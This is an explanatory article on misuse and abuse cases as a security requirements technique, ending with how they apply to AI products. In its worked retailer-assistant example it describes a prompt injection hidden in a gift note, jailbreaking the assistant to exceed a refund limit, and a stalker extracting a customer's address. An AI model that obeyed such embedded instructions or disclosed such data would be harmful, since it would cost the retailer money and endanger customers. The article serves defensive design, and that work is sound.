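# Misuse Cases from Requirements Engineering and the Anticipation of AI Misuse

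## What are misuse cases and abuse cases, and how is one written?

A misuse case is a written account of how a hostile or careless person could use a system in a way its owners do not want. It is adapted from the use case, a standard way of recording what a system is for. Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl proposed the technique in 2000. A year earlier, John McDermott and Chris Fox had introduced a similar technique, the abuse case, in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*. Both pairs wrote about ordinary software, Sindre and Opdahl about an online shop and McDermott and Fox about a computer laboratory for students. Developers of AI products also need to work out before release how people might misuse a product, and some have borrowed the technique.

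### Use cases and what they leave out

A requirement is a statement of what a system must do or be like. A functional requirement describes a function, such as "A customer can order goods." Security, safety and reliability are qualities of the whole system, and engineers classify them as non-functional (or extra-functional) requirements.

A use case describes one complete interaction between a system and an outside actor (a person or another machine) that gives the actor something of value. In McDermott and Fox's cash machine example, Mary Smith puts in her card, types her PIN, asks for the balance of her checking account, learns that she has $1,329.67 and takes her card back. That is a scenario, a single run with particular people and figures. The use case covers every such run, including branches such as the machine keeping the card after a third failed try at the PIN. In the Unified Modeling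 Language (UML), the software industry's standard set of diagrams, the actor is a stick figure, the use case is an oval, and a line joins the two. Most of the content is in the text that accompanies the diagram.

Use cases are poorly suited to security. Sindre and Opdahl observed in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* (2001) that customers seldom state a security requirement outright, but do worry about things that should not happen. A use case has no place to record those worries. Van Deursen and Cannegieter attribute the difficulty partly to habit, since people readily say what they want but often fail to think of what they don't want. An analyst who has only use cases can still write "Encrypt message" as a function of the shop, but this records a remedy without the threat it addresses.

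### The online shop

Sindre and Opdahl described unwanted behaviour in the same form as wanted behaviour. A use case is a completed sequence of actions that gives the user increased value, and a misuse case is one that ends in loss for the organisation or a particular stakeholder. The actor who initiates a misuse case is the mis-actor, whom their later papers call the misuser.

Sindre and Opdahl's running example is an online shop. The ordinary actors are a customer and an operator, with use cases such as "Register customer", "Browse catalog", "Order goods" and "Log on". The mis-actor is a "Crook", with four misuse cases: "Flood system", "Steal card info", "Obtain password" and "Tap communication". Sindre and Opdahl draw all of these in one diagram, with the crook and the misuse cases in black and the ordinary actors and use cases in white to tell them apart.

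Use cases and misuse cases share a diagram so that arrows can connect them. UML already has "includes", for a case that uses another as a part, and "extends", for a case that adds optional steps to another. When either arrow runs from a misuse case to a use case, the attacker is using a normal function of the shop. "Flood system" is the clearest example, since a crook can overload the shop using only its ordinary services. Sindre and Opdahl added two arrows that run from a use case to a misuse case, "prevents" and "detects". For example, "Encrypt message" prevents "Tap communication", and "Monitor system" is meant to detect misuse in progress.

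In 2005 Sindre and Opdahl replaced both new arrows with a pair used by Ian Alexander, a requirements engineer who worked on automotive systems with DaimlerChrysler: a misuse case "threatens" a use case, and a use case "mitigates" a misuse case. Røstad, in *An extended misuse case notation*, prefers the softer verb "mitigates" because a countermeasure is unlikely to eliminate a threat entirely. Alexander pointed out in *Misuse Cases Help to Elicit Non-Functional Requirements* that mitigation also includes prevention, detection and remedy, and that the details can go into the text to keep the diagram uncluttered.

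### "Obtain password", field by field

A diagram with an oval marked "Obtain password" gives a designer very little to go on. Sindre and Opdahl therefore took the fields that textbooks recommend for describing use cases and adapted them one at a time. Teaching slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, RIT's *Misuse Cases*, reproduce the result for the online shop. The core is the basic path, the usual course of the attack, which ends in success for the misuser:

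1. A crook breaks into a computer on the network and installs a sniffer, a program that reads passing traffic.
2. The sniffer intercepts every message with words like "login" or "password" in it, and the crook analyses them.
3. The crook collects likely pairs of username and password.
4. The crook logs on to the shop with a stolen pair.

Alternate paths cover variations, such as a crook who already has full control of the computer in step 1, or who intercepts the operator's telephone line or portable device. Extension points mark optional actions the crook might add, and capture points mark where the shop could stop or notice the attack. At step 4, for example, the stolen password may fail because the operator has changed it, because it has expired, or because the shop accepts operator logins only from a particular address.

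The template then separates two kinds of condition. Preconditions are facts that the system can ensure, here that a special "operator" account exists and that the shop lets the operator log on over the network. Assumptions must also be true for the attack to work, but the system cannot guarantee them. In this example, the assumptions are that the operator does log on over the network, or uses a home phone line. (The published example lists the home phone line twice, once for the path that concerns the portable device, which looks like a mistake.) The distinction is useful because breaking any condition that a path depends on blocks that path. If the operator never logs on remotely, the sniffer cannot capture the operator's password.

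The worst case threat field describes the outcome if the misuse succeeds. In this example, the crook holds operator powers for an unlimited time and nobody ever catches her. The capture guarantee field describes the outcome the owners want from any defence, which here is that the crook never gets those powers. It leaves the designers free to choose the method.

The misuser profile is one line, "Highly skilled, potentially host administrator with criminal intent". Under stakeholders and threats, the shop could lose turnover through sabotage, and confidence if the break-in becomes public, which Sindre and Opdahl note may be what the misuser wants. Customers could lose their privacy, and perhaps their money if the misuser finds credit card numbers. In the field for related business rules, one rule gives the operator full privileges over the shop, its computer and the host computers on the local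 network. Someone who sees that rule next to the attack might ask why one account needs so many privileges. The scope is the entire business and its surroundings, because the best defence may be a locked door or a change in office routine.

This is a lot to write about one threat, but Sindre and Opdahl present it as the finished description. Early on, they accept a name and a sentence.

### The order of work

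The analyst first identifies the normal actors and the services they want, ignoring security. As Sindre and Opdahl put it, "If there is nothing to use, there is nothing to misuse." The analyst then identifies the likely mis-actors and their misuse cases, naming them as precisely as possible. A company that fears sabotage by its rivals should write "competitor" rather than "crook", because the name implies a motive. Next, the analyst looks for links between use cases and misuse cases, especially misuse cases that include a use case, since many threats require only normal functionality. A misuse case without any such link may be what Torabi Dashti and Radomirović call an orphan in *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases*, meaning one written without regard to the system at hand.

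Sindre and Opdahl advise the analyst not to work out the "prevents" and "detects" arrows early, and not to describe countermeasures step by step. Their rule of thumb is that what the customer wants to keep from happening is a requirement, while the way to prevent it is design. The shop's owner can insist that no crook ever gets operator powers, even if the owner knows nothing about encryption. The designers can then compare the price of several ways to ensure it.

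Keeping the threat on record also helps with later decisions. Suppose users ask for a function that is convenient but not necessary, and cheap to build. If it enables a dangerous misuse that is expensive to block, its full cost includes the protection, and the team may do better to drop it. Or suppose the team judged an attack unlikely and chose a cheap, weak defence, but instructions for the attack later appear on a hackers' website. If the misuse case is on file, the team can raise its risk estimate, follow the links to the affected parts of the design, and find the more expensive defences already listed as capture points.

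### Move and countermove

In *Misuse Cases*, Alexander (2003) treats the analysis as a game like chess, in which a player finds the best move by working out the opponent's best reply. In his example, a driver wants to drive a car and a thief wants to steal it, so the driver must be able to lock the car. The thief breaks the lock and shorts the ignition, and the designers respond by locking the transmission or requiring a digital code from the key. In the diagram, these moves zigzag between white ovals and black ones. By the end, a simple piece of hardware may need software.

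This is hard to reconcile with the advice to leave countermeasures to the designers. "Short the ignition" is the thief's response to a lock, so an analyst who has not yet included a lock has no reason to think of it. Alexander accepts that analysis and design therefore become intertwined. Sindre and Opdahl partly recognised this themselves, since they suggest a second round of misuse cases to test the team's defences on paper once it has tentatively chosen them.

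His rule for arrows also loses information. It treats any link from a misuse case to a use case as a threat and any link from a use case to a misuse case as a mitigation, and it allows "includes" only between cases of the same kind. The rule is simple enough for his software tool to label arrows automatically, but it removes the original "includes" arrow that marked the normal function an attacker exploits. Røstad later restored that information with a separate symbol for vulnerabilities and an "exploit" arrow. Her example is a hospital record system with an emergency override. Doctors need the override at all hours, so it is always open to staff who want to snoop. She draws auditing and awareness training as mitigations.

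Alexander also extended the technique from security to safety. In another of his diagrams, the driver's use case is "Control the car", and the hostile agent is the weather, whose misuse case is "Make car skid". Traction control and antilock brakes mitigate it. He grants that casting the weather as a villain may appear colourful and even frivolous, but argues that people are good at reasoning about the intentions of others, so engineers may as well use that skill. *Misuse Cases and Abuse Cases in Eliciting Security Requirements* (Sia 2005), a student paper from the University of Auckland, reports that Sindre and Opdahl's first article already allowed "bad luck" and the "devil" as misusers, to cover equipment failure and sudden illness. The zigzag, which is the most productive part of the method against a thief, is much less useful for hazards like ice, because ice does not adapt to countermeasures.

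Sindre and Opdahl (2005), in *Eliciting security requirements with misuse cases*, incorporated several of these developments into the technique. A misuse case is now defined as a sequence that harms a stakeholder if it runs to completion, and a misuser may act intentionally or inadvertently. In the notation, "threatens" and "mitigates" replace the older arrows. Countermeasures appear as security use cases, Donald Firesmith's term for functions that designers add to the system to mitigate a misuse case. The template's capture points became mitigation points. Teams that find the full template too heavy can use a light version, which adds a "Threats" field to an ordinary use case description.

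The procedure changed most, and now has five steps: identify the critical assets, set security goals for each, identify the threats to those goals, analyse the risks, and define security requirements to match. Starting with assets limits the search to things worth protecting, whereas the older procedure left analysts to judge what those were. Sindre and Opdahl also recommend a library of reusable misuse cases, so that analysts don't have to start from scratch.

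### Abuse cases

McDermott and Fox proposed the abuse case to address a different problem. Security specialists had mathematical models of secure systems, but programmers under market pressure to build security features could not read them. McDermott and Fox intended the abuse case to be a simpler tool that customers could also follow.

They define an abuse case as a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors that results in harm to the system, one of the actors or a stakeholder. The harm has to be actual. An intruder who sees a session key, the secret that protects one conversation between two computers, has not yet caused such harm, but posting the key on a public website would. Each description also gives the range of privileges that an abuser might exploit, from the minimum needed to the most that the designers intend to deal with. The minimum matters because total control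 of a machine makes any abuse possible, so an analysis that considered only total control would miss the easy attacks.

McDermott and Fox use the example of a laboratory they were setting up in their own department, where students learn to attack and defend computers over the internet. It has three actors (student, instructor and administrator) and eight use cases, including "Develop Exploit", "Demonstrate Defense" and "Set Up Lab". A separate diagram uses the same symbols to show eight abuse cases, including "Copy Another Student's Work", "Tamper With Scores" and "Vandalize Lab Host". A student who cheats appears there as a new actor, "Malicious Student". This keeps the role distinct from that of the ordinary student, and McDermott and Fox mention that some customers are very sensitive about discussions of insider threats.

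The other two abusers are outsiders, and their descriptions are the most distinctive part of the method. Each description has headings for resources, skills and objectives. A "Script Kiddie" works mostly alone, using other people's tools and equipment that an individual could buy or steal from an employer. He or she wants to vandalise, steal or show off, and will spend about 24 hours on a given system. A "Nazgul", named after the ringwraiths in Tolkien, works for an organisation with a budget for doing harm and can design operating systems and cryptographic algorithms. This abuser may be able to rehearse on a copy of the target and will spend up to 90 days on the attack. These differences are important enough that one abuse is split into two cases. "Browse Exercise with Warez" uses ready-made attack tools, while "Browse Exercise with Scalpel" uses an attack made specially for this laboratory.

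For the first of these, the harm is that the laboratory's users become responsible for increasing the Script Kiddie's abilities. The privileges range from one-time control of a single student's session to administrator rights used to plant altered system utilities. Because nobody knows in advance where the flaws will be, the description covers a family of interactions, which McDermott and Fox sometimes draw as a tree where each path from root to leaf is one way to break in. The root is the laboratory, the branches are its machines and their programs (a file manager, a debugger, an editor), and the leaves are the exercise materials.

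They compare this to part of an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the alternative ways and steps of reaching it. The attacker needs only one branch at an OR node but every branch at an AND node. Misuse case diagrams can express OR through generalisation, where several specific cases fall under a general one, but Sindre and Opdahl concede that the diagrams have no explicit symbol for AND.

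Describing the abuser in detail makes it possible to refute an abuse case, which means arguing, or showing by testing, that a given abuser with given means cannot complete it. McDermott and Fox give the example of a 40-bit cryptographic key, which they say one might accept as sufficient against a Script Kiddie but not against a Nazgul. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Trying all of them in 24 hours takes about 12.7 million guesses a second, but trying them over 90 days takes only about 141,000 a second, and the Nazgul has both more time and better machines. Refutations of this kind also go out of date. A modern graphics card can make 12.7 million guesses a second, so a refutation based on the Script Kiddie of 1999 no longer holds.

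Refutations range in strength from an informal read through the code to a formal proof, so a team can rank its abuse cases and decide how much effort to spend refuting each one. For testing, McDermott and Fox suggest having people with the same skills and resources as the abuser try to abuse the system. They do not present these methods as a route to high assurance. Abuse cases are deliberately ambiguous and incomplete, and products that need high assurance still need the mathematical models.

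| | Misuse case | Abuse case |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | A sequence that causes loss or harm if it completes | A family of interactions that end in actual harm |
| Diagram | Shared with the use cases, in inverted colours | Separate, with ordinary symbols |
| Attacker | One profile field; accidents and forces of nature allowed | Resources, skills and objectives for each actor |
| Attack | Basic path, alternate paths, points of mitigation | Range of privileges, sometimes a tree of routes |
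| Countermeasures | Security use cases, linked by "mitigates" | Not in the diagram; the analyst refutes each case |

Sia emphasizes the first row. In their first article, Sindre and Opdahl mention only behaviour the owner does not want, so stealing the session key is already a misuse case. Their later definitions mention loss and harm, so the gap between misuse cases and abuse cases is narrower than the first article suggests. Sia's objection to the abuse case is stronger. If the intruder posts the key on a website and nobody visits it, it is unclear whether any harm has occurred. He also thinks it is imprudent to leave out failed attempts, as McDermott and Fox do, because somebody is still trying to harm the system.

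Sia also complains that neither technique gives detailed guidance on when to stop. McDermott and Fox do advise merging cases that differ only in trivial detail, such as two password thefts through different command shells, and they urge caution in discarding a case as unlikely. Alexander proposes a test closer to cost-benefit analysis, in which the analyst continues as long as the size and probability of the threat justify the cost of the next mitigation, given its chance of working.

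## How well do misuse cases find threats in ordinary software?

Few researchers have tested misuse cases directly against another technique, and the best-known tests all compared them with attack trees. Sindre and Opdahl, who developed misuse cases, helped to run these tests, and participants tended to find more threats with attack trees. How much this matters depends on which threats people find with each technique and whether those threats are real.

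### Comparisons with attack trees

*Experimental Comparison of Attack Trees and Misuse Cases for Security Threat Identification* (Opdahl and Sindre, 2009) reports two experiments in which students found more security threats with attack trees than with misuse cases. Karpati, Redda and colleagues, including Opdahl and Sindre, repeated the comparison with practitioners at their own workplace in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (2014). The practitioners also tended to find more threats with attack trees, which the paper presents as confirmation of the student result.

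Practitioners found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases, but Mbaka and Tuma (2024) point out in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* that the difference was not statistically significant. The student experiments found a difference in the same direction, but the one among practitioners could be due to chance. Some later summaries leave this out. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) cites both studies as showing that attack trees "allowed for better analysis", which a count of threats can't establish.

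A new result of the workplace experiment was that practitioners who used misuse cases tended to identify threats associated with earlier stages of development than those who used attack trees. A plausible reason is that a misuse case starts from what the system is for, which a team knows before it has chosen any technology, whereas the steps in an attack tree often depend on a particular technology. Early threats are useful to identify because the team can still change what the system does. Karpati and colleagues conclude that the two techniques complement each other and that practitioners should use both.

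Counting threats also gives a trivial threat the same weight as a disastrous one. *Finding security threats that matter* reports two industrial case studies that compared a systematic threat analysis with eSTRIDE, a variant that concentrates on the critical parts of a design. Participants found the same number of threats in a given time with either approach, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones.

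Some reported threats are also wrong. Mbaka and Tuma give the example of an outsider with no privileges who submits malicious code to a GitHub repository, a shared store for a program's code. This looks plausible, but the owner can set protection rules that block it. Researchers who study threat analysis therefore often measure precision (the share of reported threats that are real) and recall (the share of real threats that participants found). Recall requires a complete list of the real threats, which researchers can draw up for an exercise but no team has for its own product.

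### Students and experts on the same web shop

The most detailed numbers come from *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* (Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues, 2019), which mainly tested whether a diagram from safety engineering also works for security. A bow-tie diagram has one unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and barriers in between. The experiment used a misuse case exercise as its baseline, about a web shop that sells digital goods such as music and games.

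About 62 students, mostly working in pairs, drew 31 models over three years of the same course. Each pair received a sheet showing the shop's ordinary use cases and an attacker with no misuse cases yet, and spent about 30 minutes filling in the rest by hand. Three security experts did the same task alone. Everyone could also mark vulnerable functions using Røstad's notation.

| | Students | Experts |
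|---|---|---|
| Models | 31 | 3 |
| Misuse cases per model | 8.1 | 9 |
| Distinct misuse cases in all models | 48 | 18 |
| Vulnerable functions per model | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| Security use cases per model | 1.2 | 8.7 |

A pair of beginners wrote almost as many misuse cases as an expert, and together the students covered 17 of the experts' 18. The students' total of 48 can't be fairly compared with the experts' 18, because there were ten times as many student models. The students did much worse at identifying where the shop was vulnerable, which 24 of the 31 models did not attempt, and at proposing defences. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), Firesmith considers misuse cases highly effective for analysing threats but inappropriate for specifying security requirements. The student models fit that description. The experts proposed plenty of defences with the same notation,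 so some of the gap must come from what the analyst already knows, although neither group turned its defences into written requirements.

The students' most common entry, found in 22 of the 31 models, was malicious code hidden in the digital goods. Next came disrupting the shop (13), phishing (13), SQL or code injection (12), and false reviews (10). Malicious downloads and false reviews are problems for this particular shop, whereas phishing and injection threaten almost any website. The entries also overlap. Injection is one way to steal information, so the same attack can appear under both "Information theft" and "SQL/Code injection". Meland and colleagues grouped the students' 251 entries into 48 kinds, and acknowledge that broader categories would have produced fewer.

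All the students missed one misuse case, "Enumerate usernames", and only one of the three experts thought of it. An attacker uses the sign-up function to find out which usernames already exist, and can then guess their passwords, send phishing emails or lock the users out. Seven of the students' models included fake registrations, but none of the students noticed that sign-up reveals existing usernames even when it works normally.

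The experiment provides little evidence on whether misuse cases are better than bow-ties. Students added an average of 9.6 elements per model with either technique, but the bow-tie exercise was about cheating in digital exams and used different students and an online drawing tool. The researchers introduced that exercise with a misuse case diagram, which they credit with keeping the students focused on the event they were supposed to analyse.

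### Experience in industry

*Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases* (2005), a master's thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, studied one software team as it adopted the technique. Workshops and interviews indicated that misuse cases were easy to learn and use, and worth the time. This is evidence that a working team will accept the method, but the team tried only one technique, so the study can't show whether misuse cases find more threats than other methods. A comparison by Diallo and colleagues, which Mbaka and Tuma cite, applied misuse cases, attack trees and the Common Criteria (an international security standard) to wireless hotspots. It found misuse cases easier to learn, but their output was hard to read.

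Alexander (2002), in *Initial Industrial Experience of Misuse Cases in Trade-Off Analysis*, had a better experience with readability, though he studied train seats, which contain no software. A railway company's engineers were deadlocked over the armrests. Years earlier, the company had weakened them so that an armrest would snap off instead of injuring a passenger thrown against it in an emergency stop. Vandals then found that they could easily break off the armrests and use them as weapons. Where an armrest was missing, women had more trouble from passengers whom Alexander labels "Pests". Stronger armrests would bring back the risk of injury and might give a determined vandal enough leverage to damage the seat frame.

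Alexander put all of this into one diagram for a day-long workshop with about 20 managers, designers, maintenance engineers and quality staff. He added an "aggravates" arrow for a design choice that makes a threat worse, and a "conflicts with" arrow for two goals that the designers can't both satisfy. Once they could see the conflict, the design engineers proposed a strong, low, curved armrest and promised drawings within a week.

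Everybody at the railway already knew about vandals, so the workshop would have scored low on a count of new threats. Its value to the participants was in linking the vandals to an earlier safety decision. It is hard to say how much the diagram contributed. Alexander credits the participants' knowledge and says his methods only helped to bring it out. The mood improved noticeably when the maintenance chief explained his view, but that might have happened in any meeting that invited him.

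### Orphan misuse cases

Torabi Dashti and Radomirović object to misuse cases that only name an attack. A team can draw any attack as an oval with its name inside, but it learns nothing about its own system by doing so. By their test, a misuse case is an orphan if it includes none of the system's functional use cases.

The main example is a political party's website where visitors can register. To prevent duplicate accounts, the site shows an error message when someone enters an email address that is already registered. An adversary can use this feature as designed to learn whether a public figure has an account. If that person's email address produces the error, they are registered and probably sympathise with the party.

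The fix is to send the answer by email to whatever address the visitor enters. If the address is new, the email contains a link to continue. If it already has an account, the email tells the owner that someone tried to register with it. The adversary can't read either message and so learns nothing. But the adversary can now make the site send unwanted email to strangers by entering their addresses, so the site must also count and limit the messages it sends to each address. Torabi Dashti and Radomirović stop there, but if the limit is strict, an adversary could use up a stranger's allowance and keep that person from registering.

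They contrast this with command injection, in which an attacker types text into a form and the software executes it as an instruction. Injection can threaten almost any function that accepts input, so it isn't specific to registration. It also depends on how registration is implemented. A party that registered its members with pen and paper would not be vulnerable to command injection, but it could still reveal that someone was a member by telling a caller that the name was already on the list.

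Some of the field's own examples fail this test. Torabi Dashti and Radomirović fault Sindre and Opdahl's 2005 article for listing "get privileges" as a misuse of "register customer", and Røstad for listing an "overflow attack" on "enter user name". Other examples are too general. In a banking example that Alexander co-wrote, the misuse case is "launder money" and the mitigation is "check money laundering", which restates the goal without specifying what the bank's system should do.

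Torabi Dashti and Radomirović accept that command injection does real damage and must be dealt with, but they assign it to testing and code inspection. This is reasonable for injection, because much the same programming precautions apply whatever the form is for. Leaving injection to testing works only if the team does that testing, so a team that removes generic attacks from its misuse cases should keep them on another list.

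The rule is less convincing when a generic attack method has consequences specific to the system. "Tap communication", from Sindre and Opdahl's online shop, threatens any system on a network and includes none of the shop's use cases, but its mitigation is encryption, a function that somebody has to ask for and pay for. "Obtain password" also begins with a generic break-in, and an analyst who dropped it for that reason would never consider the operator's privileges. The objection is strongest against analysts who only write down the name of a known attack.

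Torabi Dashti and Radomirović leave a proper test of their rule to future work. Such a test would trace flaws in finished systems back to gaps in the requirements. Their evidence comes from teaching, where they saw students stop calling out arbitrary attack names once they heard that a misuse case must include a functional use case. The web shop experiment offers some indirect support. "Enumerate usernames" is almost the same misuse as the one on the party's website, and 31 pairs of students missed it, while injection appeared in 12 models. Those students had the use cases printed in front of them, so a diagram alone does not seem enough to keep people focused on the system.

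The objection also affects how to read the attack tree results, because participants can raise a count by reciting well-known attacks, and an attack tree doesn't tie the attacker's steps to the system's use cases. Some of the extra threats found with attack trees may therefore be ones a team could have copied from a public list. The published totals don't show whether this happened, but it would fit the finding that misuse cases help people find threats from earlier stages of development.

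### Misuse cases written by language models

A language model can produce a first draft of misuse cases when people are slow to think of them. In *Generating Abuse Stories and Misuse Cases using Large Language Models*, Cheh, Shing and colleagues (2024) gave five models design documents in the form of use case scenarios and user stories (short statements of what a user wants to do). Under a strict set of requirements, the models wrote misuse case scenarios and abuse stories, the hostile counterpart of user stories. They produced many, covering diverse attacks, but the results needed extensive processing before they were meaningful. Cheh and colleagues recommend that developers without security training use the models to get started, alongside the cases they write themselves.

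Models have improved greatly since 2024, so the drafts probably need less cleaning up now, but someone who knows the system still has to sort them. Generic attacks are especially easy for a model to produce because there are many public lists of them. As a quick first filter, a team could ask the model to name the use case that each misuse case includes, and set aside any misuse case that has none.

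Mbaka and Tuma designed an experiment in which participants receive a list of threats, half real and half bogus, and decide which to keep. Some get a diagram of how data moves through the system, some get advice from ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, some get both and some get neither. Mbaka and Tuma expect that people who trust the model's first answer will accept more bogus threats. They published the design after a pilot with 41 master's students, before running the experiment with practitioners.

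## How are misuse cases used to anticipate the misuse of AI products?

In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) adopted misuse cases for AI by name. They wrote the guidance at UC Berkeley to supplement the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidelines that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. They revised their guidance a month after that release. It focuses mainly on catastrophic risk, but its advice on misuse applies to any AI system.

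The phrase "misuse case" sometimes has its everyday meaning, a kind of misuse, rather than referring to the requirements engineering technique. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), for example, uses it for misuses such as propaganda and copyright infringement.

### The Berkeley guidance

Barrett and colleagues use "misuse case" and "abuse case" as synonyms for a way that an adversary or an intended user could misuse a system, whether maliciously or by accident. This definition is broader than McDermott and Fox's abuse case, which has to end in actual harm. Barrett and colleagues include accidents because one safeguard often covers both accidental and deliberate misuse. For example, software that checks its inputs will reject both an attacker's malformed entry and an honest user's typing error. A team may list accidents separately, as long as it considers them.

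The team first looks for beneficial uses beyond the intended one, including uses customers might try on their own, and then looks for misuse cases. Product developers, operations staff, interface designers, and policy and ethics specialists take part in both searches. Security staff also help find misuses, and marketing and sales staff help find beneficial uses. The team should list uses during planning and design at the latest, but should look for misuses at every stage from planning to decommissioning. It repeats the exercise at major milestones or once a year, whichever comes first. It also gives employees and outsiders a way to report misuse and protects those who do.

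The team adds the resulting list of misuse cases and their key characteristics to its risk register or threat model. The only characteristic Barrett and colleagues name is whether the adversary attacks the AI system or uses it to attack something or someone else.

Barrett and colleagues leave out much of the original technique, including the diagrams, the templates and any step that connects each misuse case to a use case. Their instructions for managing the results cover only the beneficial uses, some of which the organisation may decide to forbid or treat as high-risk. For a more detailed procedure, they refer teams to the Open Web Application Security Project's (OWASP) abuse case guide, which was written for web applications.

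Misuse cases cover more when analysts ask whether the system is the target of an attack or a means of attacking someone else. Every misuse case in Sindre and Opdahl's online shop example harms the shop or its customers. McDermott and Fox came closer to including outside victims, because a Script Kiddie who reads their example laboratory's exercises could use the lessons elsewhere. When an adversary uses an AI system against someone else, the victim may never have dealt with the system's owner. Sindre and Opdahl's 2005 procedure starts from the owner's critical assets, so it could easily miss that person. There may also be no break-in to detect, because the system is doing what its designers built it to do. Any defence then has to restrict a function that honest people also use.

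### From misuse cases to "uses, misuses, and abuses"

The Berkeley group later wrote a longer document for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (version 1.1; Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) still includes identifying "reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses, and abuses" as a high-priority step. Its examples are broad categories, such as disinformation and help with biological or chemical weapons, whereas under the earlier guidance a team drew up its own list.

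Other steps now cover some of what a misuse case used to contain. Red teams, groups who attack a system to find its weaknesses, look for dangerous capabilities. Developers track risks that they can't yet measure, and check the results before deciding whether to proceed with a model. Each organisation takes responsibility for the risks it is best placed to assess. If a shop builds on somebody else's model, the model's developer would assess risks involving weapons, and the shop would assess risks involving refunds.

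*Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, from CITRIS, a University of California research institute, describes version 1.1 as the profile's first annual update. That version lists AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, as a topic for later work. The group has since produced a separate profile for agents, according to Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*.

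### A worked example: the retailer's assistant

Suppose an online retailer adds an assistant built on a language model. The assistant can look up orders, issue refunds of up to $100 without human approval, and draft messages that customers send through the shop to couriers or gift recipients. The ordinary actors are the customer and the service employee who takes over difficult conversations. The use cases are "Look up order", "Issue refund" and "Draft message".

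| Misuse case | Mis-actor | Use case included | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a customer's address | Abusive former partner | Look up order | The customer |
| Claim a refund for goods that arrived | Refund fraudster | Issue refund | The retailer |
| Hide an instruction to pay a refund in a gift note | Dishonest customer | Look up order, Issue refund | The retailer |
| Demand a fake customs fee from a gift's recipient | Scammer | Draft message | Someone outside the shop |
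| Refund the wrong order | Hurried customer | Issue refund | The customer or the retailer |

The gift note works because a language model reads an order's details and its own instructions as the same kind of text, and may obey a command in either. The customs fee is a clear example of using the system as a weapon against someone else. In the accidental refund, the system is neither a target nor a weapon, but it is both when the former partner deceives the shop to reach its customer. A team would do better to record who is harmed than to force every case into one of the two groups.

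The former partner's misuse case is worth writing out in full. Its basic path is:

1. He opens a chat without logging in and gives the customer's name and email address.
2. The assistant asks for her phone number and a previous postcode as proof of identity, and he knows both.
3. The assistant finds her latest order and reports that the courier has delivered it.
4. He says that the parcel never came, and asks where it went.
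5. The assistant gives him the delivery address.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Misuser profile | No technical skill. Knows her personal details, habits and old passwords. Wants to find her, and will keep trying for months. |
| Alternate paths | Uses an old tablet that is still logged in to her account. Asks which collection point she uses. Suggests an address and asks the assistant to confirm it. |
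| Preconditions | The assistant can read delivery addresses and repeat them. It accepts personal details as proof of identity. |
| Assumptions | She has ordered something since she moved, and still uses an email address that he knows. |
| Worst case threat | He goes to her home and kills her. The shop never learns how he found it. |
| Capture guarantee | He does not learn from the shop where she lives or collects parcels. |
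| Related business rules | Customers can get help without logging in. The assistant should settle delivery complaints in one conversation. |
| Stakeholders and threats | The customer and anyone who lives with her could lose their safety. The retailer could lose its customers' trust. |
| Scope | The whole business, including the call centre. |

Whether an identity check is good enough depends mostly on the abuser's profile. Shops ask for a phone number or an old postcode to keep out strangers, and that may be enough for them, but a former partner already knows the answers. In McDermott and Fox's terms, the team can refute the case for the stranger but not for the former partner.

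The strongest mitigation is to remove the address from the records that the assistant receives when it looks up an order. This breaks a precondition of the misuse case, because the model can't reveal an address it doesn't have. Telling the model to keep addresses secret is easier but weaker, because the misuser can rephrase his question until one version works. Removing the address would inconvenience honest customers who think they typed the wrong house number. They would have to log in and check their account page, or phone if they ordered without an account.

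The shop could also send a one-time code to the phone number on file before discussing an order. That would lock out customers who have changed their number, and it wouldn't stop someone who still has a phone or tablet the couple once shared. An email alert about each enquiry would arrive after he had the address, perhaps in a mailbox he can read. A customer could ask the shop to send all questions about her orders to a trained employee, but she would have to tell a retailer about the abuse and then wait longer for help herself. Limiting the number of enquiries would hardly help, since he needs only one answer.

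Sindre and Opdahl recommend a second round of analysis once a team has chosen its defences, and here it reveals more ways to get the address. With the address gone from the order records, he can ask the assistant to draft a message from the "customer" asking the courier to confirm it. The shop could deliver the courier's replies only to the logged-in account, though this would inconvenience customers who ordered without an account. He can also phone the call centre, so its employees need the same rule. They may well have taken such calls before, which is a good reason to invite them to the first meeting.

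### Why "jailbreak the model" is not enough

Jailbreaking a model means wording a request so that it gets around the model's restrictions. On its own, the misuse case "Jailbreak the model" is what Torabi Dashti and Radomirović call an orphan, because it includes none of the shop's use cases. It would fit any chatbot's diagram, and the obvious mitigation, "Resist jailbreaks", only restates the goal.

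"Persuade the assistant to refund more than $100" is a better misuse case. It includes "Issue refund" and leads to a requirement that someone can build and test: the payment software must enforce the limit whatever the model outputs. Jailbreaking is then one of several ways to carry out the misuse. The former partner doesn't need a jailbreak, because the assistant is helping with a delivery complaint as its designers intended. A human clerk could give away the address in the same way.

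Barrett and colleagues' suggestion to draw misuse cases from catalogues of attacks is open to this objection. One such catalogue is MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attack techniques against AI systems. They also suggest adapting OWASP's procedure by basing abuse cases on ATLAS instead of OWASP's list of the top ten web risks. The entries in these catalogues are methods that work against many systems, so a team that copies them will collect misuse cases that aren't connected to any use of its product. However, Barrett and colleagues tell teams to pick the applicable entries, and a team that follows their sequence will already have a list of uses to connect them to. Catalogues are more useful later, when the team has a misuse case and wants alternate paths. For example, an entry about instructions hidden in data could prompt someone to think of the gift note.

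### Reasonably foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

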